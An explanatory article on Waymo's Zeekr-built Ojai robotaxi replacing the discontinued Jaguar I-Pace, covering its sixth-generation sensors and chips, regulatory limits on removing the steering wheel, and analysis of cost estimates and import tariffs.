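# Waymo's Ojai robotaxi and the replacement of the Jaguar I-Pace

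## What is the Ojai, and why is Waymo replacing the Jaguar I-Pace?

The Ojai is a four-seat electric minivan that Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds only for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Waymo and Zeekr have worked together since 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). On 28 May 2026, Waymo announced that the public would start riding in the Ojai within weeks. The van replaces the Jaguar I-Pace, which had been the only car in Waymo's public service since the spring of 2023 and went out of production at the end of 2024.

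Both cars are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver. Passengers order one in an app, and an onboard computer steers and brakes. Waymo introduced the Ojai cautiously. Its post announcing the rides, *Same Driver, new vehicle*, offered free trips in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to select riders, members of the public whom Waymo admits before a service opens to everyone. The first batch had about 100 Ojais, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026), and Waymo intended them to supplement the Jaguars at first. Employees had already been riding in the vans for months with nobody at the wheel.

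### The Waymo Driver

Waymo does not manufacture cars. Its product, the Waymo Driver, is the combination of sensors, computer and software that drives the car. When it introduced the fifth version of this system, Waymo (2020) explained that it uses several kinds of sensor because no single kind supplies enough detail in all driving conditions.

Cameras record colour and fine detail, so the software depends on them to tell a red light from a green one and to read road signs. But cameras need an external source of light, and raindrops, grime or ice on the lens spoil the picture.

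Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. The distance to an object is half the pulse's travel time multiplied by the speed of light. A pulse takes about two millionths of a second to reach a car 300 metres away and return. Thousands of these measurements in different directions produce a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surfaces around the vehicle. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works as well at night as in daylight. Heavy road spray and highly reflective signs can distort the point cloud, and Waymo (2026) reported that it had redesigned the lidar in its newest system to reduce both problems.

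Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and snow much better than light does. Its picture is coarser, but the frequency of the echo shifts with the speed of the object that reflected it, so radar immediately measures how fast the object is moving towards or away from the car. Microphones on the outside of the car pick up sirens, often before an emergency vehicle comes into view, and help the software work out which way the vehicle is travelling.

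The short-range sensors around the body show how lidar, cameras and radar work together. Lidar locates an object near the bumper to within centimetres, and the camera image of the same spot helps the software identify it. The fields of view overlap on purpose, so that if dirt blocks a camera, lidar and radar still cover that part of the road. Waymo (2024) described such backup as essential to an autonomous system. These are the manufacturer's own accounts, and they explain the design better than they show how well it performs.

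The sensors' overlapping coverage depends on the shape of the car. Each kind of sensor needs its own field of view, and Waymo (2020) wrote in a companion post on the fifth-generation hardware that it had to place the sensors carefully so they did not block one another. An arrangement that suits a low Jaguar may not suit a tall van. Moving the Driver to a new car therefore means working out again where the sensors go and adapting the software to what they now detect.

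The software also calculates the car's precise location by matching live sensor data against detailed maps that Waymo makes of its service areas, Automotive Dive reported.

The I-Pace uses the fifth generation of Waymo's self-driving system, the Waymo Driver. The Ojai uses the sixth, which has fewer sensors, including less than half as many cameras. The Ojai is the first car to carry public riders with the sixth-generation system.

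### How a base vehicle becomes a robotaxi

In its February 2026 account of the new system, Waymo described its business as "building a Driver and not a vehicle". It buys a base vehicle (a complete car without the self-driving equipment) from a carmaker and then adds the Driver, a step it calls integration.

Waymo and Zeekr agreed at the outset how to divide the work on the Ojai. Zeekr would design and develop the van at its centre in Gothenburg, Sweden, and Waymo would take delivery in the United States and integrate the Driver there, according to TimesLIVE's *Waymo and Zeekr partner on e-hailing pod* (2021). The arrangement was still in place in January 2026, when Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli confirmed that Zeekr makes the vans in China and that they receive Waymo's sensors and software only after import, as George (2026) reported in *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name*.

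Integration takes place in Mesa, Arizona, near Phoenix, in a 239,000-square-foot factory that Waymo runs with Magna, a Canadian company that builds cars for other brands. The factory opened in autumn 2024, according to a Waymo spokesperson cited in *Waymo Is Far From Done With The Jaguar I-Pace* (Levin, 2025). Magna already knew the Jaguar well, since its Austrian subsidiary had built every I-Pace.

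Waymo's May 2025 post *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* describes the work at the factory. Workers install the Driver, and Waymo then validates and commissions it before the car may carry anyone. A car for the Phoenix fleet can drive itself out of the building and pick up its first passenger less than 30 minutes later. Cars for other cities travel to a local depot and can enter service within hours of arriving. Waymo was describing its experience with Jaguars, the only cars it was then putting into public service, but it had planned the factory for several models and named the Zeekr van as the next.

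Every month, a Reddit user photographs the Mesa lot from above and counts the vehicles at each of the two stages. Electrek's *Waymo has nearly 1,000 robotaxis waiting at its Arizona factory* (2026) reported the August 2026 count of 953 Ojais, of which 684 had their sensors and 269 were still base vehicles. The figures are unofficial, but they show that Waymo can have hundreds of base vehicles waiting for sensors and hundreds of finished robotaxis waiting to enter service.

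### From the Pacifica to the Ojai

Before it relied on the Jaguar, Waymo used the Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid minivan, which it introduced in late 2017 and ran on the fourth-generation Driver. In 2018 it also chose the I-Pace and announced plans for up to 20,000 of them. It introduced the fifth-generation Driver on the Jaguar in March 2020 and said the new sensors cost half as much as the previous generation's.

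Waymo ran the Pacifica and the I-Pace in parallel for three years. In March 2023, it announced in *Paving the way toward a fully electric ride-hailing fleet* that it would retire the older Driver and bring the I-Pace to the eastern suburbs of Phoenix, where the Pacifica minivans still ran. The change made the service fully electric and left Waymo with a single model. The company saw this as an advantage for the time being, because its technicians and depots would have only one kind of car to support while it prepared the next.

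By then Waymo had already announced, in December 2021, that it would put its Driver into a new electric Zeekr that designers in Sweden were developing specifically for ride-hailing (Waymo, 2021). The I-Pace is a car for private buyers that Waymo adapted. The Zeekr was to have a flat floor, a low step and a wide opening without the usual pillar between the front and rear doors. Waymo also promised that riders would one day have a cabin with no steering wheel or pedals.

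Waymo did not present the van's sixth-generation Driver until August 2024, when it stressed the system's lower cost and suitability for winter weather. Two months later, Waymo (2024) named a second car for the same system, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an electric SUV that Hyundai was to assemble in Georgia. The van was originally called the Zeekr RT, but in January 2026 Waymo renamed it after Ojai, a city in California. Bonelli told George that Waymo changed the name because American consumers are not especially familiar with the Zeekr brand. Driverless rides for employees and their guests began the following month.

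Waymo announced public rides in the Ojai nearly four and a half years after the Zeekr agreement. It had settled on the Ojai more than two and a half years before Jaguar confirmed the end of the I-Pace, so it cannot have begun looking for a new car because the old one was being discontinued. Jaguar's decision did, however, give the planned change a deadline. Waymo's stated reasons for the change were a cabin better suited to passengers and, later, a system that costs less and is suited to mass production.

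### Why Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace

Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace for financial reasons unrelated to robotaxis. In July 2024 Adrian Mardell, the chief executive of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), told investors that the company was eliminating five Jaguar models with "close to zero profitability". Law (2024) also quoted him as saying that JLR had not made any money on any of the five. Jaguar confirmed that production of the I-Pace in Graz, Austria, would stop that December, according to Top Gear's *Jaguar has stopped building the XE, XF and F-Type* (2024).

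The I-Pace was expensive to build. In Autocar's *Goodbye Jaguar I-Pace*, Steve Cropley attributed this to a versatile but costly contract manufacturer, a battery pack that came from Poland and Jaguar-designed motors that were far from the cheapest available. Buyers faced a high price, regular software faults and a real-world range of a little over 200 miles, while Chinese, German and Korean rivals undercut the car.

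I-Pace sales had peaked early. Kane (2024), in *Jaguar I-Pace*, reported that Jaguar sold just over 17,000 worldwide in 2019 but only 3,894 in the first half of 2024. Kane blamed strong competition, including from the Tesla Model Y, and the lack of any significant battery or range upgrade in six years.

JLR had also changed its strategy for Jaguar. It now wanted to sell fewer cars at much higher prices and planned three new electric models on a platform of its own. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR ends SUV production at Magna Steyr amid electric shift*, JLR signed its contract with Magna when it was short of factory space, and it has since opened a plant in Slovakia. The I-Pace, an ageing car built by an outside contractor, did not fit JLR's new plans.

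Waymo's orders probably could not have kept the I-Pace in production. Jaguar had sold 66,750 I-Paces by mid-2024. In May 2025, Waymo had about 3,500 in service or awaiting conversion, equal to roughly 5% of that total. The 20,000 cars planned in 2018 would have made a larger difference, since they exceed Jaguar's sales in the I-Pace's best year, but Waymo never came close to that number.

The timing was awkward for Waymo because it was expanding. In May 2025 it provided more than 250,000 paid trips a week in four metropolitan areas and was preparing to open in Atlanta, Miami and Washington. By January 2026 Bonelli was talking about adding more than 20 cities within the year, and he told George that Waymo would need every vehicle it could get. Yet the company could no longer order the only car that carried its passengers. Each Jaguar lost to a crash or wear would shrink the fleet, and growth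 beyond the existing stock depended on the Zeekr van and the Hyundai Ioniq 5, neither of which had yet carried the public with Waymo's new system.

### The last Jaguars

The size of that stock is harder to establish because two published accounts appear to conflict. In a May 2025 post, Waymo said it had received its final delivery from Jaguar "earlier this year", had over 1,500 vehicles in its commercial fleet, and would "build" over 2,000 more autonomous I-Paces through 2026. Eight months later, George wrote that Waymo still had about 1,000 I-Paces on order. But Jaguar had stopped production in December 2024 and had already made its final delivery, so it had none left to supply.

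The most likely explanation is that when Waymo wrote of building I-Paces in Mesa, it meant installing its Driver in finished Jaguars it already had. Journalists who covered the May 2025 announcement understood it that way. Levin reported that Waymo had taken its last delivery and would now outfit the cars, and CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026* also described retrofitting a final shipment. The 1,000 cars of January 2026 would then be the Jaguars from this stock that the factory had not yet converted.

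A rough calculation supports this reading. From the beginning of May 2025 to the end of 2026 is 20 months, so a programme of 2,000 cars required about 100 conversions a month. At a steady pace, the factory would have finished about 800 by early January 2026, leaving about 1,200, which is close to George's figure. George did not state where the cars were, and the pace may have been uneven. Still, given the dates, "on order" almost certainly meant that the Jaguars were already built and Waymo was waiting for its own factory to convert them.

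Autocar's *More than 2000 Jaguar I-Pace EVs to become autonomous taxis* mistakenly reported that these late Jaguars would carry the sixth-generation Driver. The 29 cameras it lists belong to the fifth generation, and Waymo reserved the sixth for new models, beginning with the Zeekr van. Waymo was therefore still adding cars with its older system while it prepared to launch the newer one.

The Jaguars have hundreds of thousands of miles left before retirement, according to George. Bonelli expected the fleet to shift gradually towards Zeekr and Hyundai vehicles, with some cities using all three models. Waymo also named the I-Pace as part of its paid driverless fleet in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises robotaxi services in the state.

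By autumn 2026, the replacement was well advanced in at least one place. *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026* (Herger, 2026) reports a count of about 98 Jaguars and 102 Ojai vans at a San Francisco depot on 7 October, the first time the Ojais had outnumbered the Jaguars there. The margin was only four vehicles, and a count of parked cars on one afternoon is a poor guide to the national fleet.

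## How do the Ojai and its sensors differ from the Jaguar?

The two cars that now share Waymo's depots use the same kinds of sensor in different numbers.

| Sensor | Jaguar I-Pace | Ojai | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 | 16 (55%) |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 | 1 (20%) |
| Radars | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | 17 (42.5%) |

The total number of sensors falls from 40 to 23, or by 42.5%, which matches the 42% reported in The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* and EV Magazine's *Waymo Debuts the Ojai, Its First Purpose-Built Electric Robotaxi*. The Next Web compared the new total with the Jaguar's 29 cameras alone, which would be a cut of only 21%. The 42% figure is correct only if the Jaguar's lidars and radars are counted too.

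The Ojai has 17 fewer sensors than the Jaguar, and 16 of those are cameras. Whether it can detect as much as the Jaguar therefore depends mostly on whether its 13 cameras can capture as much as the Jaguar's 29.

### Settling the count

Published counts of the Ojai's sensors differ. Some reports say it has five lidars, which would bring the total to 24 sensors, exactly 40% fewer than the Jaguar has. AutoTechInsight listed 16 cameras, five lidars and six radars, a total of 27, or 32.5% fewer.

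Waymo's own figures show that the new system has 13 cameras, not 16. When Waymo introduced the system in August 2024, it listed 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. In February 2026 Waymo gave no totals but wrote that the new system used less than half as many cameras as the old one. The old system had 29, so the new one has at most 14. Waymo gave the number 13 again six months later, in a post about the car's computer.

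The evidence that the Ojai has four lidars is a little weaker, because it rests on the 2024 post and Waymo could have changed the design since. But InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* still gave four when Waymo announced public rides, and so did Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. The Jaguar's five lidars are easier to confirm, because in 2020 Waymo described one with a full 360-degree view and four smaller ones around the sides of the car.

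### How 13 cameras can replace 29

The main change is a new 17-megapixel imager, the light-sensitive chip behind the lens. Waymo wrote that it can see all around the car with fewer cameras than it would need with 5- or 8-megapixel sensors.

The detail a camera records depends on how many pixels cover each part of the scene. If a lens spreads 8 megapixels over twice the area, each pedestrian gets half as many pixels. A 17-megapixel imager can cover about 2.1 times the area of an 8-megapixel one in the same detail, or 3.4 times the area of a 5-megapixel one. Waymo cut the number of cameras by a factor of 2.2, so the extra pixels roughly make up for the fewer cameras if the Jaguar's have about 8 megapixels each. That figure is an assumption, since Waymo compared the new imager with typical car cameras and not with the Jaguar's.

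However, higher resolution cannot make up for a lost viewpoint. The Jaguar has what Waymo calls peripheral cameras, which look around a truck in front to check whether the car can overtake. A sharper camera directly behind the truck could not do this. The Jaguar also has six cameras at waist height on the front, sides and rear, beside its four short-range lidars, as Grant described in *Tech deep dive* (2020). Waymo attributes the Ojai's smaller number of sensors partly to better placement. The van's height may also help, because a camera on a taller roof can see over more of the traffic.

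Waymo claims that the new lidar has a longer range and captures finer detail, and that new software improves the radar's performance in rain and snow. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*).

Neither total includes the microphones. Waymo places them around the dome on the roof, where they pick up less wind noise and can better locate a siren. Waymo also uses them to listen for railway crossings.

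### Waymo's own chips

If all 13 cameras use the new imager, they capture a total of 221 million pixels each time they shoot together. The car's computer has to turn these pixels into driving decisions within milliseconds. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) introduced a chip the company designed for the first step, processing the raw data from the cameras, lidars and radars.

Waymo's engineers explained the chip at the Hot Chips 2026 conference, and ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covered the talk slide by slide. The chip starts processing each picture before it is complete, running only a few hundred lines behind the camera. It combines successive frames to remove the random speckle in pictures taken in poor light. It then stores the picture at several sizes and cuts out the regions the software needs, each at a suitable scale.

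This last step makes the large imagers practical because the software can process a distant pedestrian in full detail without doing the same for the whole sky. One camera can then do part of the work of both a wide-angle and a telephoto camera.

Graphics processors on the same chip turn the laser and radar echoes into points and maps. A neural network then merges these with the camera data into one description of the scene for the rest of the driving software.

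Waymo wrote that these chips together perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second. According to ServeTheHome, each chip performs 160 trillion and uses less than 75 watts. If Waymo and ServeTheHome count operations the same way, the car needs at least seven chips. Seven would use less than 525 watts, or about half a kilowatt-hour per hour of driving. That is a small part of the battery's capacity, although the rest of the computer uses power too.

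### What happens when a sensor fails

Waymo said when it introduced the smaller sensor set that it had kept the backup needed for safety. The sensor counts support this for failures that a different kind of sensor can cover, since the Ojai has as many radars as the Jaguar and only one fewer lidar.

The Ojai has 13 cameras, compared with the Jaguar's 29, so it has much less backup if one fails. If the cameras divided the full circle around the car equally, each would cover about 12 degrees on the Jaguar and about 28 on the Ojai. The actual angles differ because cameras overlap and several may face the same way, but losing one camera on the Ojai still takes away a much larger share of the view. This matters most for reading traffic lights and signs, where only another camera facing the same way can replace a failed one. Waymo did not announce how many of the 13 cameras face forward.

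It also did not say which of the Jaguar's lidars the Ojai lacks. If the Ojai keeps the roof lidar, its three short-range lidars cover the area that four cover on the Jaguar.

If every camera is equally likely to fail, the Ojai, with 13 cameras, will have less than half as many camera faults as the Jaguar, with 29. It should therefore need camera repairs less often, but it will lose more of its view each time a camera fails.

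If some sensors fail, the remaining ones have to see well enough for the car to stop safely, but not to finish the trip. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, explains that when a car meets conditions it cannot handle, the system must be able to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means a safe stop.

The Ojai's computer has two halves that normally share the work, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), a guide for police and firefighters who deal with the Jaguar, lists backup computing for that car too, along with backup for its sensors, steering and brakes.

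In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the Ojai, as it had the Jaguar, for all types of road, all speed limits and all hours. The department thus accepted that the Ojai's 23 sensors could do the work of the Jaguar's 40. But the approval does not measure how well either car detects pedestrians, and most of the evidence that the Ojai detects its surroundings better still comes from Waymo.

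### Inside the van

The Ojai is taller and boxier than the Jaguar, but Waymo says its footprint is only 1% larger. The extra interior space comes mostly from the higher ceiling and flat floor.

The finished van has the low step planned in 2021 and, as ArenaEV reported, the opening without a central pillar. Passengers enter through sliding doors, which cannot swing out into the path of a cyclist. The Jaguar will not drive itself while any door is open, so a passenger who leaves one open can strand the car. Waymo compares the Ojai's doors to an elevator's, and if they close as reliably, the van will avoid this problem.

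The Ojai van has more room than the Jaguar but carries no more people. Waymo tells customers that both cars take up to four riders, who can use any seat except the driver's. The Ojai has two seats in front, including the one at the steering wheel, and three behind.

Not every passenger prefers the Ojai. A travel blogger who had expected a Jaguar wrote in TravelSort's *Waymo Ojai* that the seat fabric was scratchy compared with the Jaguar's smooth leather, and that the front seat did not recline as far. This is one person's opinion of one ride, but it concerns the cabin, which Waymo presents as the van's main attraction.

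The Ojai has braille markings, controls that work with screen readers and a handle built into the seat for people who need support getting in or out. These features help blind passengers and people who can walk a few steps, but the van is not suitable for someone who has to stay in a wheelchair. According to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, those passengers travel in separate vehicles with human drivers. In Phoenix, Waymo's support staff order one for them, while in Las Vegas passengers have to call a local taxi company.

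The Ojai's three screens, one in front and two in the back, no longer all show the same thing. A passenger travelling alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls, while the other two screens may show only the trip's progress or the music, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*. Passengers can also ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to change the temperature or tell them about a building outside. Gemini can pass on a request to pull over, but it cannot otherwise steer or route the car and has no access to live driving data. It became available to all Ojai riders in August 2026, according to Alvarez's *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (2026).

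The first vans were light blue. A silver version followed in October 2026.

### Battery, charging and repair

The Ojai's battery holds 93 kilowatt-hours, compared with the Jaguar's 90. The van has one 200-kilowatt motor that drives the rear wheels, while the Jaguar has two motors that drive all four.

Charging could be a larger difference, but accounts of the Ojai's voltage conflict. ArenaEV reported an 800-volt electrical system, while earlier information for first responders gave 400 volts, about the same as the Jaguar's. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so at the same current an 800-volt battery would charge twice as fast as a 400-volt one, provided the charger can supply that voltage. Faster charging would give Waymo more hours of service from each van.

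According to EV Magazine, the van is also easier to clean, and its modular design simplifies repairs. Both would matter more to Waymo than to a private owner, since dozens of passengers may use the same van in a day and it earns no fares while it is being repaired.

### Is the Ojai really purpose-built?

Quartz (2026) described the Ojai as Waymo's first vehicle designed specifically as a robotaxi rather than converted from a consumer car. InsideEVs called it a heavily modified version of an electric car that Zeekr had developed, and both descriptions are partly right.

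The Ojai is closely related to the Zeekr Mix, a family van sold to private buyers in China. The two vehicles share a platform, meaning the same basic structure and electric running gear, and both have sliding doors, a low floor and no central pillar. The Mix went on sale in 2024, before the Ojai entered production that December, so the Ojai is easily mistaken for a Mix with sensors on the roof.

Some features of the Zeekr Mix, a family car, may have come from the robotaxi. Waymo and Zeekr announced the robotaxi in December 2021, and Zeekr showed a concept version in November 2022, well before it presented the Mix in April 2024.

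"Purpose-built" fairly describes the Ojai's body and cabin but is less accurate for the platform, which the two vans share. The term also doesn't explain why the Ojai still has a steering wheel, even though it was designed to drive itself.

### Why the steering wheel is still there

In 2021 Waymo had promised a cabin without a steering wheel. The obstacle was the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which every new car sold in the United States must meet. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, without advance government approval of each model, and must recall any that do not. The Ojai went through the same process. In February 2025 Zeekr announced three recalls, covering a single van, to add a stop to a seat rail, update the software and replace parts in the rear pillars.

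The standards were written when every car had a human driver, and several assume one. The brake standard requires a brake that the driver operates by foot, so a car without a brake pedal fails it. The standard for stability control, which keeps a car from skidding, includes a test in which a machine turns the steering wheel by set amounts. Nobody can carry out that test on a car without a steering wheel.

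In 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes the standards, told Google's self-driving car project, Waymo's predecessor, that the agency could treat the software as the driver for some purposes. But the brake standard required a "foot control," and the agency said it could not interpret those words to mean something else. Google would need an exemption or a rule change. In 2022, the agency adapted its crash-protection standards to cars without manual controls but left the brake requirement in place.

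While Zeekr was developing the van, a manufacturer could normally obtain an exemption for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, too few for Waymo, which wants its Arizona factory to turn out tens of thousands. Zeekr could certify the van under the ordinary rules, which have no such limit, by keeping the wheel and pedals. The US Department of Transportation announced in September 2025 that it would revise several standards for cars without manual controls, but by then Zeekr had been producing the van for nine months.

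The Next Web described the Ojai's steering wheel as removable, so Waymo may be able to take it out later. For now the wheel has practical uses. Waymo's California permit also covers driving with a trained person at the wheel, who can take over from the software. On the Jaguar, a firefighter can press a button on the wheel to call Waymo's staff, who can then switch the car to manual control so that someone can move it. If Waymo removed the Ojai's wheel, the fifth seat could carry a passenger.

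## How much cheaper is the Ojai?

The most widely repeated estimate is that an Ojai costs about $125,000 and a Jaguar robotaxi about $200,000, a saving of $75,000 per car. Neither figure comes from Waymo. The Ojai is probably cheaper, but the saving may be much smaller, because estimates of the Jaguar's cost vary widely and the $125,000 appears to leave out a tariff that more than doubles the price of the base vehicle.

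### What Waymo has said

Waymo has explained why the new system costs less but not how much less. When it presented the sixth-generation Driver in August 2024, it promised a "significantly reduced cost". In February 2026 it described where the savings came from, again without a figure, and it did not mention cost in the post that announced public rides in May.

The simplest of these savings comes from using fewer cameras. Waymo wrote that its new 17-megapixel camera costs about the same as a traditional car camera, so using 13 instead of 29 should save money unless the Jaguar's cameras were far cheaper. Lidar has become cheaper across the industry over the past five years as carmakers began fitting it to consumer cars, and radar chips have become cheaper too. Waymo's own chips now do work that previously needed several separate components. Carmakers also prepare the base vehicles for the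 Driver before delivery, which makes it easier to equip them in large numbers.

Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli also linked the smaller number of sensors to lower cost and simpler manufacturing. In Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025), Ryan McNamara, the company's vice president of operations, credited the Arizona factory with "cost efficiency". The Miami Herald reported that the Ojai costs less than the Jaguar both to build and to equip. Every dollar figure for these costs comes from outside Waymo.

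### Where the $125,000 comes from

The earliest known source for the $125,000 is Molla's January 2026 article, *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla*. Molla took the retail price of a similar van, $38,000, and added $85,000 for the driverless equipment, an earlier Morgan Stanley estimate, for a total of $123,000. For the Jaguar, Molla took a car that sells for about $75,000 and added $120,000 to $130,000 for equipment, for a total of $195,000 to $205,000.

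Four months later, The Next Web attributed both totals to Morgan Stanley. The bank may have published both, but Molla's article clearly attributes only the $85,000 to it. The $125,000 therefore looks like a journalist's sum, based partly on Morgan Stanley's work. Molla did not mention a tariff, and the components add up to $125,000 without one.

Better evidence for the $38,000 appeared in August 2026, when Forbes examined records of the vans' arrival in the United States. According to Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet*, import declarations value each van at around $38,000. Carscoops compared this with a sticker price of $39,000 in China, which is presumably for the closely related Zeekr Mix, since Zeekr builds the Ojai only for Waymo. Importers can reduce the duty by declaring a low value, but a false declaration is illegal, so the declared value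 is a better guide to the Ojai's price than the retail price of another van.

It may already be slightly out of date. In October 2026, Waymo introduced the silver Ojai with leatherette seats, carpet, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger. These probably cost more than the fabric seats and plainer trim of the first vans.

The Jaguar's price is less certain. According to longform.social's *Why Waymo settled for the wrong car* (2026), Waymo paid about $50,000 per car instead of the normal $70,000 or so because it ordered thousands. The article doesn't name a source for this, but a large buyer would normally expect a discount. The article puts the cost of a finished Jaguar robotaxi at $120,000 to $200,000, and Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization* gives roughly $150,000. The usual comparison uses $200,000, which is near the top of the range, so the saving it gives is also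 near the high end.

### From a forecast to a Waymo figure

Many reports say that the sixth-generation hardware costs less than $20,000 per car. The figure seems to come from a December 2025 Electrek commentary, *Waymo shuts down ‘can’t scale’ argument with quick test to fully autonomous*, which gave it as an expected cost and named no source. In the same sentence, the commentary said the fifth-generation system had cut costs by more than 50%.

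In February 2026, Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* repeated the $20,000 figure, citing only Electrek's earlier article, but this time applied the 50% reduction to the sixth generation. Newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) then attributed both the $20,000 figure and the halving of cost to Waymo, although neither appears in Waymo's February announcement.

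Quartz was more careful in May, describing the $20,000 as a target and crediting Electrek. But in August, Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US* stated that Waymo had said the hardware cost less than $20,000. Eight months earlier, the figure had been a forecast without a source. It could still be right, since Electrek may have heard it from someone who knew, but the later reports do not confirm it.

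The alternative figure of $25,000 comes from coverage of the vans' import records. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* describes it as a rough estimate that excludes installation. Neither CleanTechnica nor Carscoops says who made the estimate. Gary Black Tracker (2026), a page that follows the investor Gary Black, gives a similar total of $24,000, with $10,000 for the sensors and $14,000 for the computer.

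Morgan Stanley's estimate of $85,000 is more than three times the lower hardware figures. The bank may have included installation, or it may have made its estimate before lidar and computing prices fell. The gap of $60,000 to $65,000 is almost as large as the whole saving that people attribute to the Ojai.

### Why reports give two tariff rates

An importer pays a tariff as a percentage of a car's declared value when the car enters the country. Several tariffs can apply to the same car, and because customs calculates each one on the declared value, the total rate is the sum of their percentages.

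The United States normally charges a 2.5% tariff on imported cars. In 2024 the Biden administration raised an additional tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%, which brought the total to 102.5%. Waymo said at the time that it was monitoring the situation, according to Carscoops. In April 2025 the Trump administration added a 25% tariff on imported cars. The three tariffs add up to 127.5%.

Reports of the Forbes investigation give different tariff rates. Carscoops and Electrek gave 127.5%, while AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis despite 102.5% tariffs* gave 102.5%. None of them lists the separate tariffs, but the difference is exactly 25 percentage points, so the lower rate probably leaves out the 2025 tariff. 127.5% is therefore more likely for the vans that arrived in 2026, which are most of those imported so far.

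The table shows what each rate does to a van with a declared value of $38,000 and hardware costing $20,000 to $25,000.

| | 127.5% tariff | 102.5% tariff | No tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared value | $38,000 | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Duty | $48,450 | $38,950 | $0 |
| Base vehicle after duty | $86,450 | $76,950 | $38,000 |
| With hardware | $106,450–111,450 | $96,950–101,950 | $58,000–63,000 |
| Remainder up to $125,000 | $13,550–18,550 | $23,050–28,050 | $62,000–67,000 |

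At the higher rate, the van and its hardware cost about $106,000 to $111,000, which leaves $14,000 to $19,000 for integration within a $125,000 total. That remainder is plausible, since Black allows $10,000 for integration and shipping. Using his estimate, an Ojai would cost roughly $116,000 to $121,000.

This is close to Molla's $125,000 but does not confirm it, because Molla assumed expensive hardware and no tariff, while the table assumes cheap hardware and a high tariff. If Morgan Stanley's $85,000 for the equipment is correct and Waymo also pays 127.5% duty, an Ojai costs $171,450, and the saving over a $200,000 Jaguar shrinks to $28,550.

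Black's own estimate for the Ojai is much lower, at $75,000 delivered. It consists of a $40,000 van, $24,000 of sensors and computing, and $10,000 for integration and shipping, which add up to $74,000. It also excludes duty. A 127.5% tariff on the van would add $51,000 and bring the total to $125,000.

Electrek expected the finished Ojai to cost less than half as much as the Jaguar, even with the 127.5% tariff. If the Jaguar cost $200,000, the Ojai would have to cost less than $100,000. With $20,000 of hardware, its declared value could then be no more than about $35,000, even if integration cost nothing. The reported value is $38,000, so on these figures the Ojai would cost more than half as much as the Jaguar.

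The tariff is also a reason to install the Driver in Arizona. If Zeekr fitted $20,000 to $25,000 of hardware in China, the duty on it would add about $25,500 to $31,900 per van. The connected vehicle rule, which restricts Chinese car technology, is another reason for Waymo to install its own electronics.

Waymo had imported more than 3,200 vans by August 2026. If it paid the 127.5% duty on all of them, the total was about $155 million.

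### Does Waymo avoid the tariff?

Two published accounts suggest that Waymo pays much less than $48,450 in duty per van, or none. The Next Web wrote that Waymo imports stripped-down bodies worth only $10,000 to $20,000 each. A 127.5% tariff on those would be $12,750 to $25,500 per van.

The import declarations contradict this, since they list the van's value as about $38,000. The Next Web gave the same price for the base vehicle but did not explain why customs would accept a valuation of half that or less. The vans arrive without Waymo's sensors and without Chinese connectivity hardware, but Electrek noted that the battery, bodywork and cabin are still Zeekr's. At an assumed $80 per kilowatt-hour, the 93-kilowatt-hour battery alone would cost about $7,400. That would leave about $2,600 of a $10,000 valuation for the motor, doors, seats and body.

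According to the other account, from longform.social, Zeekr completes the vans in Gothenburg, Sweden, where they undergo a "substantial transformation" that makes them European products. Under customs law, a product made in more than one country generally originates in the last one where it underwent such a transformation, becoming a new article with a different name, character or use. A car that Zeekr built in Sweden from Chinese parts might therefore count as Swedish.

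But Zeekr only designed the Ojai in Gothenburg, and it builds the van in China. Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* reports that ImportGenius, which analyses shipping records, found that Zeekr had sent the vans to the Port of Los Angeles. Those records do not name Waymo as the recipient, as CleanTechnica points out, but Zeekr has no other known American customer for the van.

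Designing a car in Sweden does not make it a Swedish product for customs purposes. The longform.social article cites no shipping record or customs ruling to show that any assembly took place there, and it seems to confuse where the van was designed with where it is built.

Waymo therefore almost certainly pays the full tariff, which makes the Ojai expensive compared with Waymo's next car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Molla put the Ioniq 5's price at $35,000. Hyundai was to assemble it in Georgia, so Waymo would not pay import duty on the finished car. With the Ojai's hardware, it would cost $55,000 to $60,000 before integration, about $51,000 less than an Ojai. However, Longform.social mentions unidentified reports that the Hyundai will cost about as much as the Jaguar.

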